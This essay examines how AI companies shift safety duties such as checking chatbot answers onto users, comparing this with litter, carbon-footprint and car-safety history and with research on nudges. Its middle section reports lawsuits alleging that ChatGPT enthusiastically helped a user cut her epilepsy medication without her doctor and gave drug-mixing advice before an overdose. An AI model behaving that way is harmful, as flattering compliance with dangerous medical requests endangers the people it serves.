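# Making Individual Users Responsible for AI Safety: How It Is Done, What It Leaves Out and When It Is Fair

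## What it means to make users responsible for AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. The companies that build AI systems do part of this work, and the people who use the systems do another part. Companies ask users to check a chatbot's answers, accept terms of use, set controls for their children and monitor software that acts on their behalf. Governments and researchers often make similar requests. Supporters consider these tasks a normal part of using a powerful tool, while critics say they let the makers of a risky product pass the risk to its buyers.

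The best-known request to users is a line of small print in ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) quotes the line as an example of quietly transferring the work of verification to users. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* says that the model can sound confident when it is wrong and that users should treat its output as a first draft. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* extends the advice to teenagers. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use of AI* (2026) goes furthest, since it makes the company's mission of benefiting all of humanity depend on "safe and thoughtful use by everyone". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in an interview reported by the Free Press Journal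 that OpenAI will keep telling users to double-check until the product is provably more reliable than a human expert in every domain. His explanation is candid and the advice is hard to fault, but it gives users a duty with no end date.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the idea in more general terms when he testified before a United States Senate committee on 8 May 2025. Senator Eric Schmitt had asked how America could avoid what he regarded as European censorship of online speech. Altman answered that adults need a lot of freedom to use AI as they wish, and that OpenAI wanted to "trust them to be responsible with the tool" (*Senate Hearing 119-143*). He also promised "some guardrails and very wide bounds", which Maitra and colleagues leave out when they quote him. Earlier in the hearing, he had told Senator Brian Schatz that people want products that are generally safe, and that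 passengers boarding an airplane do not think about "doing the safety testing" themselves. The two statements are in tension but compatible, since an airline can test the aircraft and still expect passengers to fasten their seat belts. The dispute is over which safety tasks belong to the company, as testing does, and which belong to users, as fastening a seat belt does.

At the same hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar described a bill that would have the Commerce Department develop ways to teach consumers to use AI safely. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed that consumers need this teaching and said companies should help provide it, according to Klobuchar's office. *Who is Responsible?* (2025), a survey of research on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), concludes that users must turn from passive consumers into "systemic guardrails". Its "Symmetric Responsibility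 Model" makes developers accountable for transparency and alignment (roughly, how closely a system follows human intentions) and users accountable for how they apply and spread the output. The symmetry is doubtful, because users see only the output and lack the developer's staff, test data and access to the model itself. *Safety Nudges* (2026) takes a more modest approach. It reports a trial of a tool that alerts people to risks while they chat, which was meant to help spread responsibility from developers to designers, independent tools and users.

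### The parties and the senses of responsibility

Four parties recur in these disputes. A *developer* builds an AI model and decides how to train and safeguard it. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own product or work. A *user* is the individual who operates the product, usually as a consumer. A *third party* is someone harmed by the system who neither built it nor chose to use it. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Public messages tend to leave out third parties, because a notice on a screen reaches only the person looking at it.

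In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four senses of "responsible", adapting a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. *Causal* responsibility means being a cause of something. *Role* responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. *Legal* responsibility means being liable to be punished or to pay compensation. *Moral* responsibility means being the author of an act or outcome, which makes it proper for others to ask for one's reasons and, depending on the answer, to assign blame or praise.

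Suppose a pharmacy chain has built a health app on another company's language model. A man with epilepsy, whose tablets make him drowsy, asks the app whether he can halve the dose for a week. The app's answer is a confident but incorrect yes. He halves the dose, has a seizure while driving and injures a cyclist.

Porter and colleagues count as a cause of the injury anyone who contributed a necessary element to a set of conditions that were together sufficient for it. The developer counts because it trained a model that gives dosing advice. The pharmacy chain counts because it offered the model to patients without blocking such questions, and the man counts because he acted on the reply. Even the cyclist counts, because she would not have been hit if she had stayed at home. Since nearly everybody is responsible in this causal sense, it settles neither liability nor blame. Porter and colleagues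 warn against the common mistake of attributing the whole harm to the person with the nearest causal link to it, who in this case is the man with the tablets.

Roles are harder to establish. The developer's role clearly includes testing, and a pharmacy's includes care over what it tells patients about drugs. Whether the man had the task of checking the answer depends on whether a notice under a text box can give him that task. Porter and colleagues propose that, for a role to be imposed fairly, the task should be clear, suit the context, be manageable with the support the person has, and not conflict with their other duties. "Check important info" is unclear. The man asked because he did not know the answer, and the notice does not explain how to tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's advice to take medical questions to a qualified expert is much clearer, and it is easy to follow if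 he can ring a pharmacist.

Legal responsibility has its own conditions. In a common-law claim for negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Under strict product liability, the injured person does not have to prove fault. Contracts, with few exceptions, create duties only between the people who made them. The app's terms may therefore limit what the man can claim from the pharmacy chain, but they would not usually bind the cyclist, who has not agreed to them.

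Moral responsibility, according to Porter and colleagues, requires control and knowledge: the person acted voluntarily, without undue pressure, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that they fell short of a duty or of a standard of care that others could fairly expect. The man had control but only partial knowledge, because he knew that chatbots make mistakes but not that this reply was one. The developer could not foresee this man or this question, but it could foresee that some of its chatbot's answers would be wrong and that some people would act on them. The Free Press Journal put the share of incorrect responses at about 10 per cent for GPT-5, the OpenAI model that Turley was discussing. The man could have prevented one accident with a phone call, while the developer could have changed every reply of that kind at once. The software cannot share the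 blame. Porter and colleagues treat AI systems as neither legal persons nor moral agents, and they note that talk of handing moral responsibility to a machine can help people and companies escape their own.

Cases close to this one have reached American courts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports on Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who died of a seizure. Her family alleges that ChatGPT had coached her in lowering the dose of her epilepsy drug. Her parents argue that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a tapering schedule for her, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. By 2025 Wan was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with the chatbot, and she told it she saw it "as a friend". When she wanted a lower dose of an antidepressant,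 she asked it whether they could cut the pills without telling her doctor. ChatGPT agreed enthusiastically and referred to "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told the *New York Times* they had never heard.

Details like these make it harder to say what a user knows. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out that people may treat such systems as collaborators whose judgments they can defer to, and that the appearance of reasoning can make them less cautious even when they know that the system understands nothing. Such a user has read the notice about mistakes, but the rest of the conversation encourages them to trust the system.

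Responsibility can also concern the past, as blame or compensation for a harm that has happened, or the future, as a duty to prevent one. "Check important info" is a sensible precaution against future harm, but a company that repeats such a precaution after the harm raises a difficulty. In May 2026 the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued OpenAI over an overdose that they attribute to ChatGPT's advice on mixing drugs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson expressed sympathy, said that the conversations took place on a version no longer available, and added that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care". That last statement would be advice before an overdose, but afterwards it suggests that the student knowingly took a risk, which is a claim about him that needs its own evidence.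 The family's claim is about the product. They allege that ChatGPT at first refused his questions about drugs, and that an updated model began to answer them.

Someone can have a duty to fix a problem without being to blame for it. A developer that could not have foreseen a particular failure may deserve no blame for it but still have to repair the model. Having a duty also does not make someone to blame whenever harm occurs. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics holds that liability should "always" attach to people according to their role in an AI system's life cycle. Porter and colleagues object that a role is necessary but not sufficient for liability, since harm can occur even when no one in those roles has done wrong.

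Surveys on who is responsible for AI tend to blur these senses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, defined responsibility as a combination of an actor's obligation, capability and causal influence. On a five-point scale, the experts rated developers of general-purpose AI highest for most risks, gave governments, regulators and standards bodies medians of 4 to 5, and judged users and affected people to be moderately responsible at most. The public seems to hold a similar view. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), 48.9% of participants thought that regulators and governments should address the risks, 46.7% named AI companies and 11.6% named end users. Opinion polls cannot establish what users owe, but these results suggest that the companies' messages have not convinced many people that safety is mainly the user's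 job.

### Responsibilization

*Responsibilization* is sociologists' term for the process that makes people "individually responsible for a task" that would earlier have been the duty of another, usually a state agency, or that nobody would have recognised as a responsibility at all. The criminologist Pat O'Malley gave this definition in a 2009 dictionary of policing, and *Responsibilisation in Govermentality Literature* (Juhila, Raitakari and Hansen Löfstrand, 2017) reproduces his entry. O'Malley associates the process strongly with neoliberal politics, which moves decisions from the state to markets and individuals. In that setting, he adds, the word implies that people had been avoiding the duty, or that the welfare state had taken it from them and given it to experts.

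Both halves of the definition fit chatbots. A patient who looks up a dose in the leaflet with his tablets relies on other people's checking, but a patient who asks a chatbot has to check the answer himself, so that duty has moved to the user. Reading fluent machine-written prose for errors that sound exactly like facts was nobody's job before chatbots existed, and users got this new task by default.

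O'Malley had worked out the idea long before the dictionary entry. In "Risk, Power and Crime Prevention" (1992), he argued that political programmes shape techniques of risk management, which do not spread simply because they work better than older ways of governing. Insurance can pool a risk across a whole population, or each household can buy its own cover, and the arithmetic is much the same. Crime prevention was becoming the household's responsibility, through locks, alarms and private insurance, and burglary victims were coming to be seen as people who should have taken precautions. O'Malley called this outlook prudentialism.

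In *The Limits of the Sovereign State*, Garland (1996) describes how governments put such a shift into practice. British crime rates had been high for decades, and the police, courts and prisons could not bring them down. Ministers found this hard to admit because states promise to protect their citizens from crime. Some responded with tough talk about punishment. Central government also developed what Garland termed a "responsibilization strategy", in which it tried to get people and organisations outside the state to act against crime. Officials set out to identify who could reduce the opportunities for crime, and then to ask whether those people had a responsibility to do so and whether anyone could enforce it. The simplest technique was the publicity campaign, which used advertisements and leaflets meant to raise awareness and create a sense of duty. A chatbot's small print is a similar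 technique.

Later uses of the word often overlook two of Garland's observations. First, he denied that the state was merely shifting its work onto others, since its agencies grew during the same years and it took on the new work of coordinating everybody else. Second, government targeted companies as well as individuals. It persuaded car manufacturers to build better security into their products, and it encouraged insurers to give discounts in areas with Neighbourhood Watch, the schemes in which residents look out for crime on their own streets. The difference between those measures matters for AI. A steering lock fitted at the factory protects careless owners as well as careful ones, whereas Neighbourhood Watch depends on residents keeping watch. Garland remarked that political commitment to the watch schemes far exceeded their success in preventing crime.

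People accept the extra work because it is presented to them as freedom, according to the sociologist Nikolas Rose, who often wrote with Peter Miller and whose explanation most later scholars have followed. In the late twentieth century, governments of the left and right, from Finland to Australia, began to treat citizens as people who make choices, and tried to act on them "through shaping and utilizing their freedom", as Miller and Rose put it in a passage that Juhila and colleagues quote. Citizens make their own decisions, but amid norms, expert advice and warnings about what a sensible person would decide. If they decide badly, the authorities may restrict their freedom and try to correct them. Altman's remark in the Senate has nearly the same structure. The company first gives users freedom, expects them to act responsibly in return, and trusts them only within "very wide bounds".

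Ronen Shamir, in "The Age of Responsibilization" (2008), drew attention to the moral side of this arrangement. Governing at a distance requires people and firms to accept a duty as their own and act on it without being ordered to. Shamir's main concern was corporate social responsibility, in which companies voluntarily take on social and environmental duties. His analysis applies to both AI companies and their users, because the companies that ask users to be responsible also present themselves as responsible. Voluntary responsibility on either side can take the place of an enforced rule. Juhila and colleagues cite the sociologist John Clarke's observation that when responsibility is a moral matter, people see a bad result as the act of an irresponsible person and overlook the shortage of better options.

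The history fits AI imperfectly. In Garland's Britain, a state that had promised to protect the public asked the public to share that work. With chatbots, the seller usually does the asking, and it gains directly if a court or a newspaper accepts that the user should have checked. Also, no public body was checking chatbot answers before users took on the job.

### Risks that come from decisions

In *Risk Society* (1986), the German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that the typical dangers of modern life, such as radiation and toxic chemicals, differ from earthquakes and storms because human decisions create them. People chose to use the reactor or the pesticide, often for good reasons, and could have chosen otherwise. Bad advice about epilepsy tablets is a risk of this kind. It depends on how the developer trained the model, whether the model refuses questions about doses, how confident its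 wording sounds, and when the company judged the product fit for release. The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is true, but it leaves out these decisions and so makes the mistakes sound a little like natural events.

Beck's other claim is that many institutions can contribute to a danger without any of them having to answer for the harm, which he called "organised irresponsibility". Ordinary rules can produce this without any conspiracy. If a victim must prove which particular polluter made them ill, for example, each additional polluter makes it harder to hold any one of them to account. One of Beck's examples was a Bavarian lead crystal factory whose dust fell visibly on the surrounding town. Three other glassworks in the area had the same emissions, and the judge offered to drop the charges in return for a fine.

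AI products offer similar opportunities to shift blame. In the epilepsy case, the developer can truthfully point to the pharmacy's app, the pharmacy to the model, and both to the man who halved his dose. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with disasters such as Chernobyl, calls this pattern "Kick the Can" and lists it among the lessons the field has failed to learn: providers disclaim downstream harms, and responsibility falls on operators and users. Dividing responsibility among users lets every institution avoid it, even though, unlike in the situation Beck described, somebody does answer for the harm. The users are a very large number of separate people, each with one small failure to check and none with any say over the model.

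Law can assign responsibility differently. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes European rules that follow an action along the chain from provider to deployer to overseer. The high-risk provisions of the EU's AI Act, which do not yet apply, require deployers to use a system as instructed and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. The revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. *The Conscience Fallacy* supports this general approach but considers the chain too short, because the rules do not trace a model's judgment back through the many people and decisions that formed it.

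### Freedom or fear

Pyysiäinen, Halpin and Guilfoyle (2017), in *Neoliberal governance and ‘responsibilization’ of agents*, argue that Rose's explanation of people's motives is incomplete. They accept that the appeal of freedom moves people to take on responsibility, but think that scholars have largely ignored another mechanism. Drawing on social psychology, they argue that people also take on responsibility when something threatens their sense of personal control, so insecurity and fear can have the same effect as the promise of choice. In Australian agricultural policy, for example, they trace the shift in responsibility partly to farmers' efforts to keep control of their affairs under uncertainty.

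Both motives are easy to imagine among users of AI. A student may accept responsibility for a chatbot's errors in exchange for fewer restrictions. A father who has read about overdoses may stay up late working through the parental controls because he suspects that nobody else will protect his child. Telling him that the freedom on offer is an illusion would miss the point, since he isn't acting to gain freedom. People drawn by freedom should resent a duty that brings no extra choice, while people driven by fear should gladly give the duty up once they trust somebody else to do the protecting. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) provides a little evidence about what users want. Its respondents disliked phrases such as "AI gets things wrong" and preferred a direct prompt to "double-check for accuracy". That hints that people would rather hear what they can do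 than what they should worry about, though they may not act on a phrase they like.

A more basic objection is that "responsibilization" has become a catch-all. In one short review, Juhila and colleagues report its use for smoking and diet, unemployment, old age, homelessness policy in Sweden and the weekly schedules of residents in a Finnish supported-housing unit. A term this broad may explain very little, because anything asked of an individual becomes a case of neoliberal government. The anthropologists Susanna Trnka and Catherine Trundle argued in "Competing Responsibilities" (2014) that the standard account does not easily account for duties people take on out of care for one another, or as their side of a social contract. The word also sounds like an accusation, so a writer who shows only that a responsibility has moved can appear to have shown that the move was wrong. Even Maitra and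 colleagues, who want the burden back on companies and governments, agree that courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited false information from AI.

The term "responsibilization" is still useful if it means only a shift in who has to perform a task, whether or not the shift is a good one. Many people with diabetes measure their own blood sugar and adjust their own insulin, which clinics once did for them, and plenty are glad of the independence. They also have a meter, some training and a nurse they can call. Whether it is fair to make users responsible for checking a chatbot depends on whether they have comparable support and on what the developer could have done instead.

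## How industries have presented shared risks as personal choices

Long before OpenAI told users to check important info, drinks companies, oil companies and carmakers argued that the harm from their products came mainly from how people used them. They were partly right, since people do throw bottles out of car windows, leave the heating on and drive too fast. But it is misleading to treat users' behaviour as the only cause of the harm.

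### How to make a responsible consumer

In *Creating the Responsible Consumer* (2014), Markus Giesler and Ela Veresiu of York University in Toronto argue that somebody has to create the responsible consumer, whereas most people assume that consumers become responsible by learning what their purchases do to the environment, their health and society. Giesler and Veresiu divide the work of creating this consumer into four processes.

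Giesler and Veresiu describe four processes that make consumers responsible for shared problems. *Personalization* recasts a political problem as a matter of individual consumption, so that global warming is blamed on people who fail to live sustainably. *Authorization* legitimizes this view and makes changing consumers' behaviour look like the only workable solution. *Capabilization* gives consumers the means to act, usually by creating a market, such as the one for hybrid cars, efficient appliances and eco-friendly light bulbs. In *transformation*, consumers adopt the new ethical picture of themselves and judge their own purchases by it. In *An inconvenient truth* (2014), a summary issued by the University of Chicago, Giesler and Veresiu say that business gets new markets while the pressure to solve the problem falls on the individual.

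Their evidence comes from the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, where they followed initiatives on poverty, climate, health and debt over several years. In openDemocracy's *Responsible consumption and the moral-industrial complex*, Giesler quotes a regular delegate, the former US vice-president Al Gore, who called global warming "really not a political issue, so much as a moral one" and then talked about the things we buy and the cars we drive. Gore's remarks are a good example of personalization, but he also spent years arguing for a carbon tax, so talking about personal choices did not stop him from wanting new laws.

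Speeches at Davos are also better evidence of what powerful people propose than of what everyone else comes to believe. *Reconceptualizing Consumer Responsibility* (McGregor, 2025) reviews research in which consumers resist being made responsible, or argue over who should take responsibility and for what, so the fourth step can fail.

### Litter

The American campaign against litter went through all four steps. In *Cashing In*, an interview for the history programme BackStory, the historian Bart Elmore explains that American drinks companies once charged a deposit on each bottle and got 96% of their bottles back. In the 1930s and 1940s they began to switch to disposable cans, which they did not have to collect, wash or ship back. Roadsides filled with rubbish, and by the 1960s citizens were demanding that the industry deal with it. Twenty-two members of the House of Representatives supported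 a bill in 1970 to ban throwaway containers, and by 1972 Oregon and Vermont had passed laws requiring deposits.

Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter organisation, dates from 1953. Elmore says that the brewing, soft-drink and packaging industries founded it to deflect blame. The organisation's *Key Milestones in Our History* lists a broader group at the founding meeting, including the Boy Scouts, garden clubs and state highway departments as well as the packaging and beverage industries. Both accounts can be true, since an industry may pay for a campaign that many people join for good reasons.

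The organisation's most famous advertisement, from 1971, presented pollution as a matter of personal behaviour. An actor dressed as a Native American paddles past smoking factories to the side of a highway, where somebody throws a bag of rubbish from a car and it lands at his feet. He sheds a tear, and a narrator says, "People start pollution. People can stop it," without mentioning the factories.

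Authorization came from respected partners and from research. First Lady Lady Bird Johnson joined the cause in 1965, and the Ad Council, which produces public-service advertising, helped make the 1971 film. Keep America Beautiful ran a national litter study in 1968 and published research in 1973 on why people litter, which is a reasonable question but a different one from why people suddenly had so much to throw away.

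Consumers needed somewhere to put the containers. Companies first tried private recycling centres, some of them at petrol stations, but Elmore told BackStory that these were expensive and that people would not bring back containers with no price on them. The industry then turned to kerbside collection. According to Conversable Economist's *Was curbside recycling the invention of beverage companies* (2012), drinks and canning companies joined waste firms, scrap dealers and environmental groups such as the Sierra Club in pressing for federal grants. *The American Beverage Industry and the Development of Curbside Recycling Programs, 1950–2000* (Elmore, 2012) calls the promise of recycling "a powerful weapon" against deposit bills in the 1970s and 1980s.

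Keep America Beautiful introduced a classroom curriculum in 1979, and a generation of households learned to rinse and sort their recycling. Ten states had deposit laws for drink containers by the end of the 1980s, and only Hawaii has joined them since, in 2002. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that, in a later dispute over deposits in Atlanta, the city official who presented Coca-Cola's statement against them also sat on Keep America Beautiful's board with executives from Coca-Cola and Pepsi.

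The results favour deposits. The Container Recycling Institute, which campaigns for deposits and so has an interest in the figure, says drinks-container litter fell by 70% to 85% under deposit laws. Elmore says about 70% of the plastic bottles most often used for water still went to landfill after nearly three decades of kerbside collection. The two figures measure different things, but both fit the drinks companies' own early experience that people return containers they have paid a deposit on.

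Litter is only partly a case of blaming the individual, though, because kerbside recycling is a public system, with lorries and sorting plants. Elmore thinks the system is a good one, but he objects to people paying for it through their taxes after the advertisement had blamed them for the pollution.

### The carbon footprint

Oil companies had a harder product to defend, because oil does its damage when customers use it as intended. In the early 2000s, the British oil company BP spent more than $100 million a year in the United States on a campaign with the slogan "Beyond Petroleum". The campaign popularised the idea of a personal *carbon footprint*, the greenhouse gases that one person's way of life produces. BP put a footprint calculator online, and *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) reports that nearly 300,000 people completed it in 2004. Campaigners, newspapers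 and government agencies then built their own calculators, which suggests that many people with no stake in oil found the idea useful.

Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, looked for the same message in 180 documents on climate change from Exxon, Mobil and the merged ExxonMobil: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed articles and 76 *New York Times* advertisements in the style of opinion pieces. They used software to compare how often each term appeared in different sets of documents, adjusting for length, and to test whether the differences could be due to chance.

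The company's advertisements were about people who needed energy, while its staff wrote privately about what burning oil and coal does to the atmosphere. The word "consumers" appeared 21 times in the advertisements and never in the internal papers, which are about twice as long in total. "Demand" was about four times as frequent in the advertisements. "Fossil fuel combustion" appeared 48 times in the internal papers and once in the advertisements.

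Some of that gap must come from the kind of writing, since scientists briefing managers will always use "combustion" more than a copywriter does. The content of particular advertisements is stronger evidence. One from 2007 offered readers "simple steps to consider", such as heating and cooling their homes efficiently and checking their own emissions with an online calculator. Another, from 2000, praised conservation as prudent and, in the same sentence, warned against regulation that might prove wasteful. Supran and Oreskes concede that consumer demand is part of the problem, and that this kind of framing works without false statements.

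Companies have also used the personal-choice argument in court. Tobacco companies invoked "freedom of choice" in public to defend the right to smoke, and in litigation to argue that smokers had chosen their illnesses. In 2018, a lawyer for Chevron defended five oil companies against Californian cities seeking compensation for climate damage. He attributed emissions to energy use, saying, "It's the way people are living their lives." The judge dismissed the case and asked whether it would be fair to ignore "our own responsibility in the use of fossil fuels".

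### Saying "please" to a chatbot

AI now has its own small version of the carbon-footprint debate. When someone on X wondered in April 2025 how much money OpenAI had lost on people saying please and thank you, Altman replied, "tens of millions of dollars well spent". That was friendlier than the account given by Maitra and colleagues, who write that he said politeness to chatbots wastes money and computing power. Other people turned his remark into a duty for users. According to Maitra and colleagues, commentators urged people to be less polite, and researchers calculated how much energy a thank-you uses.

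All four steps appear here on a small scale. The advice treats a data centre's electricity use as a matter of how polite users are, and the academic calculations give that advice authority. A proposed carbon label for AI systems would let users choose the efficient ones. The last step happens when a user feels slightly guilty about typing "thanks".

Users' guilt about the energy their ChatGPT queries use seems misplaced, because each person's share is so small. In June 2025 Altman put the average query at about 0.34 watt-hours. Sending 20 such queries a day for a year would use about 2.5 kilowatt-hours, enough to boil roughly 25 litres of water. Dropping "please" would save a tiny part of that. OpenAI was then handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day, which at the same average would use about 310 gigawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. This total excludes training,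 and a long task for an AI agent uses far more energy than a short question. The company's choice of model, chips and power supply affects the energy use of every query.

A per-query figure can also reassure users rather than make them feel guilty. Altman compared his figure to the energy an oven uses in a little over a second, which makes the total sound negligible. Either way, the figure draws attention to the only quantity a user can see and away from the total, which only the company can measure. Maitra and colleagues prefer the measures that the UN Environment Programme proposes, including corporate transparency, more efficient algorithms and regulation.

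Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, present a more serious case. Character.ai added a notice that its characters are not real people, and Replika warned that its AI "is not equipped to give advice". Maitra and colleagues ask why teenagers can use a product that needs these notices, though they don't call the notices themselves unreasonable. They pointed out in 2025 that Replika still had no effective age check. It is a lot to expect a lonely fifteen-year-old to be sensible about a product built to feel like company. The parallel with oil is limited, because Supran and Oreskes could compare the advertisements with decades of internal papers, and a disclaimer on its own cannot show that a company wrote it to avoid regulation.

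### Cars

Carmakers also argued that road safety depended on drivers, but they lost that argument in the 1960s. For much of the twentieth century, American efforts to make roads safer concentrated on improving drivers, with lessons, slogans, fines and jokes about "the nut behind the wheel". Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed the manufacturers, who sold cars with steering columns that could impale a driver and dashboards hard enough to kill. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. In September 1966 the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars.

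William Haddon, the physician who first ran the new safety programme, approached crashes as an epidemiologist approaches disease, separating what happens before, during and after a crash. Driver error mostly occurs before the crash, but much of the injury occurs during it, when the body hits the inside of the car. Engineers can make that impact less deadly whoever caused the crash. By 1968, new cars had to have seat belts and steering columns that collapse on impact.

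In 1966 about 51,000 people died on American roads, or 5.5 for every 100 million miles driven. In 2019 about 36,000 died, or 1.1 per 100 million miles, although Americans drove some three and a half times as far. Not all of this decline was due to the law. The death rate had already fallen by about three-quarters between the early 1920s and 1966, though it crept up in the early 1960s. After 1966, motorways replaced more dangerous roads, emergency medicine improved, and states raised the drinking age and punished drunk driving more severely. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers were offsetting the extra protection by taking more risks. Later research has mostly found a smaller effect.

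Charles Kahane, of the federal road safety agency, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives since 1960. More than half of them he credited to seat belts. A seat belt needs a manufacturer to fit it and a person to fasten it, and in the early 1980s only about one American in seven did so. States then began to require it by law, and by the 2020s about nine in ten wore one. So the driver never stopped being responsible. What changed was that the driver's part became a single easy action, with a proven benefit, in a car that somebody had already made safer. (Driver-assistance systems have since given drivers a much harder task, that of supervising the car.)

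### The i-frame and the s-frame

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein are behavioural scientists who spent years trying to help people make better choices, and now think this was partly a mistake. They distinguish between seeing a problem as a matter of individuals' thoughts and behaviour (the *i-frame*) and as a matter of the rules, norms and institutions in which individuals act (the *s-frame*). In the i-frame, obesity is a failure of self-control and the remedy is a calorie label, while in the s-frame it has to do with what food companies make and sell, and the remedy might be a tax on sugar.

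Policies divide in roughly the same way. Individual-level measures try to change what each person does, while system-level measures change the product, the incentives or the law. Defaults are hard to classify. Chater and Loewenstein usually count automatic enrolment as individual-level, or "i-frame", because people can still opt out. But a default that a company sets for every user is part of the product, and it protects people who never open the settings page, so for AI it makes more sense to treat it as system-level.

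They changed their minds partly because individual-level measures achieve so little. They cite DellaVigna and Linos's analysis of every trial run by two large American "nudge units", which test small changes, such as a reworded letter, meant to steer people towards a better choice without compelling them. Across 126 randomised trials and 23 million people, the average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to journals' tendency to publish successes. An effect of 1.4 points means 14,000 more people in every million, which is worth having if it costs only the price of a letter, but it is much too small to replace a rule.

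A measure may change behaviour without changing the outcome. When Swiss suppliers put customers on a more expensive green electricity tariff by default, over 85% of individuals and 75% of businesses stayed on it for years. Chater and Loewenstein point out that the suppliers mostly reassigned green power they already had and did not generate more as a result.

The two authors also suggest looking at how a problem varies over time and between places. Human impatience did not suddenly increase when obesity did, and people who migrate tend to take on the obesity rate of the place they move to, so the cause is probably their surroundings. Similarly, if people accept more wrong answers after a company releases a more flattering or confident chatbot model, the increase comes from the model, since the users are the same people as before.

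Chater and Loewenstein note that some s-frame policies backfire. They blame incentives more than wicked executives, because a company that profits from the present rules will pay for campaigns about personal behaviour and lobby against changing the rules. They have since made their case to general readers in the book *It's On You* (2026).

### Does talk of personal responsibility weaken support for regulation?

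Chater and Loewenstein's most serious charge is that individual-level measures do harm by drawing support away from better ones, which psychologists call crowding out. Their main evidence is six experiments that Loewenstein ran with David Hagmann and Emily Ho and published in 2019.

In the first study, 201 Americans considered a tax of $40 on each ton of carbon. Half of them could only accept or reject the tax, and 70% accepted it. The other half could also choose a nudge, which would enrol households in a green energy plan unless they opted out. In this group, 55% chose the tax, either alone or together with the nudge. A repeat of the study with 800 people found smaller drops in support for the tax, from 72% to 63%, and from 46% to 38% when the researchers spelled out what the tax would cost. Neither drop was statistically significant on its own.

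Support for the carbon tax fell from 45% to 26% when the researchers also offered participants the green energy nudge. To test whether people disliked adopting two policies at once, they offered some participants a nudge about retirement savings instead, and support stayed at 44%. People with relevant training reacted similarly. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, 76% supported the carbon tax if they considered it first, compared with 59% if they considered the nudge first.

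The last experiment is the most useful for people who write warnings or run education campaigns. Support for the tax was 70% when it came first and 60% when the nudge came first, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers also told people how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax rose to 72%, and the nudge stayed about as popular as before. People seem to drop a painful policy when they overestimate a painless alternative, and describing the alternative honestly largely prevents this.

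Other studies have produced conflicting results. In Werfel's experiment in Japan, households that had to report their own energy-saving actions became less supportive of a carbon tax, especially those that reported the most. Palm and colleagues, whom Supran and Oreskes cite, found that messages about individual behaviour made people less willing to act themselves or to support candidates who favoured climate action. Truelove and colleagues, however, had mixed results on recycling. Maki and colleagues pooled many studies and found that taking one environmentally friendly action slightly strengthened people's intentions to take others, but slightly reduced both the further action they took and their support for policy. Sparkman, Attari and Weber concluded in 2021 that a focus on personal behaviour rarely hinders support for climate policy and can increase it.

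Seeing their own carbon footprint did not significantly weaken people's belief in collective responsibility, according to *Can information about carbon footprints backfire*, a report from NIM, a German institute that studies consumer decisions. Asked who should pay for a carbon-neutral economy, participants assigned 15% of the cost to consumers, 38% to the public sector and 47% to business.

Crowding out is probably real, usually small, and strongest when people believe that the easy measure will solve the problem. These experiments concerned energy, recycling and pensions, and the effect could be larger or smaller for AI. Few people in surveys expect end users to deal with AI's risks, so there is little sign that companies' messages have displaced public support for regulation.

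Campaigns aimed at individuals can still draw attention away from legal reform without changing anyone's mind about it. A minister who spends a year on an AI literacy campaign has less time for a liability bill. Chater and Loewenstein add that individual-level (i-frame) measures are easier to test, because a government can send two versions of a letter to randomly chosen citizens but cannot give a random half of them a different legal system. Supporters of larger reforms therefore have to rely on historical arguments, such as the one about cars, instead of precise trials.

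### When private choices become public pressure

Defenders of individual action can reasonably reply that people who change what they buy may go on to demand a change in the law. In 1791, after Parliament had rejected a bill to end the slave trade, opponents of slavery in Britain stopped buying sugar from the West Indies. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson estimated that about 300,000 people took part. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. Nobody can say how much the boycott contributed, but it gave people without a vote, including nearly all women, a way to join the campaign. Willis and Schor found in 2012 that Americans who shopped according to their principles were also more active in politics. That may only mean that committed people do both, but it is evidence against the idea that such shopping generally makes people less willing to act politically.

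Maitra and colleagues draw a different lesson from the campaign against slavery. They borrow Matej Cíbik's point that calling for the abolition of slavery worked better than calling for the freeing of slaves, because it directed attention to the law and away from individual owners. The sugar boycott suggests that the two kinds of appeal can help each other. The boycott was political because its members acted together, in public, with a demand for Parliament, whereas a person who quietly leaves "please" out of a prompt makes no such demand.

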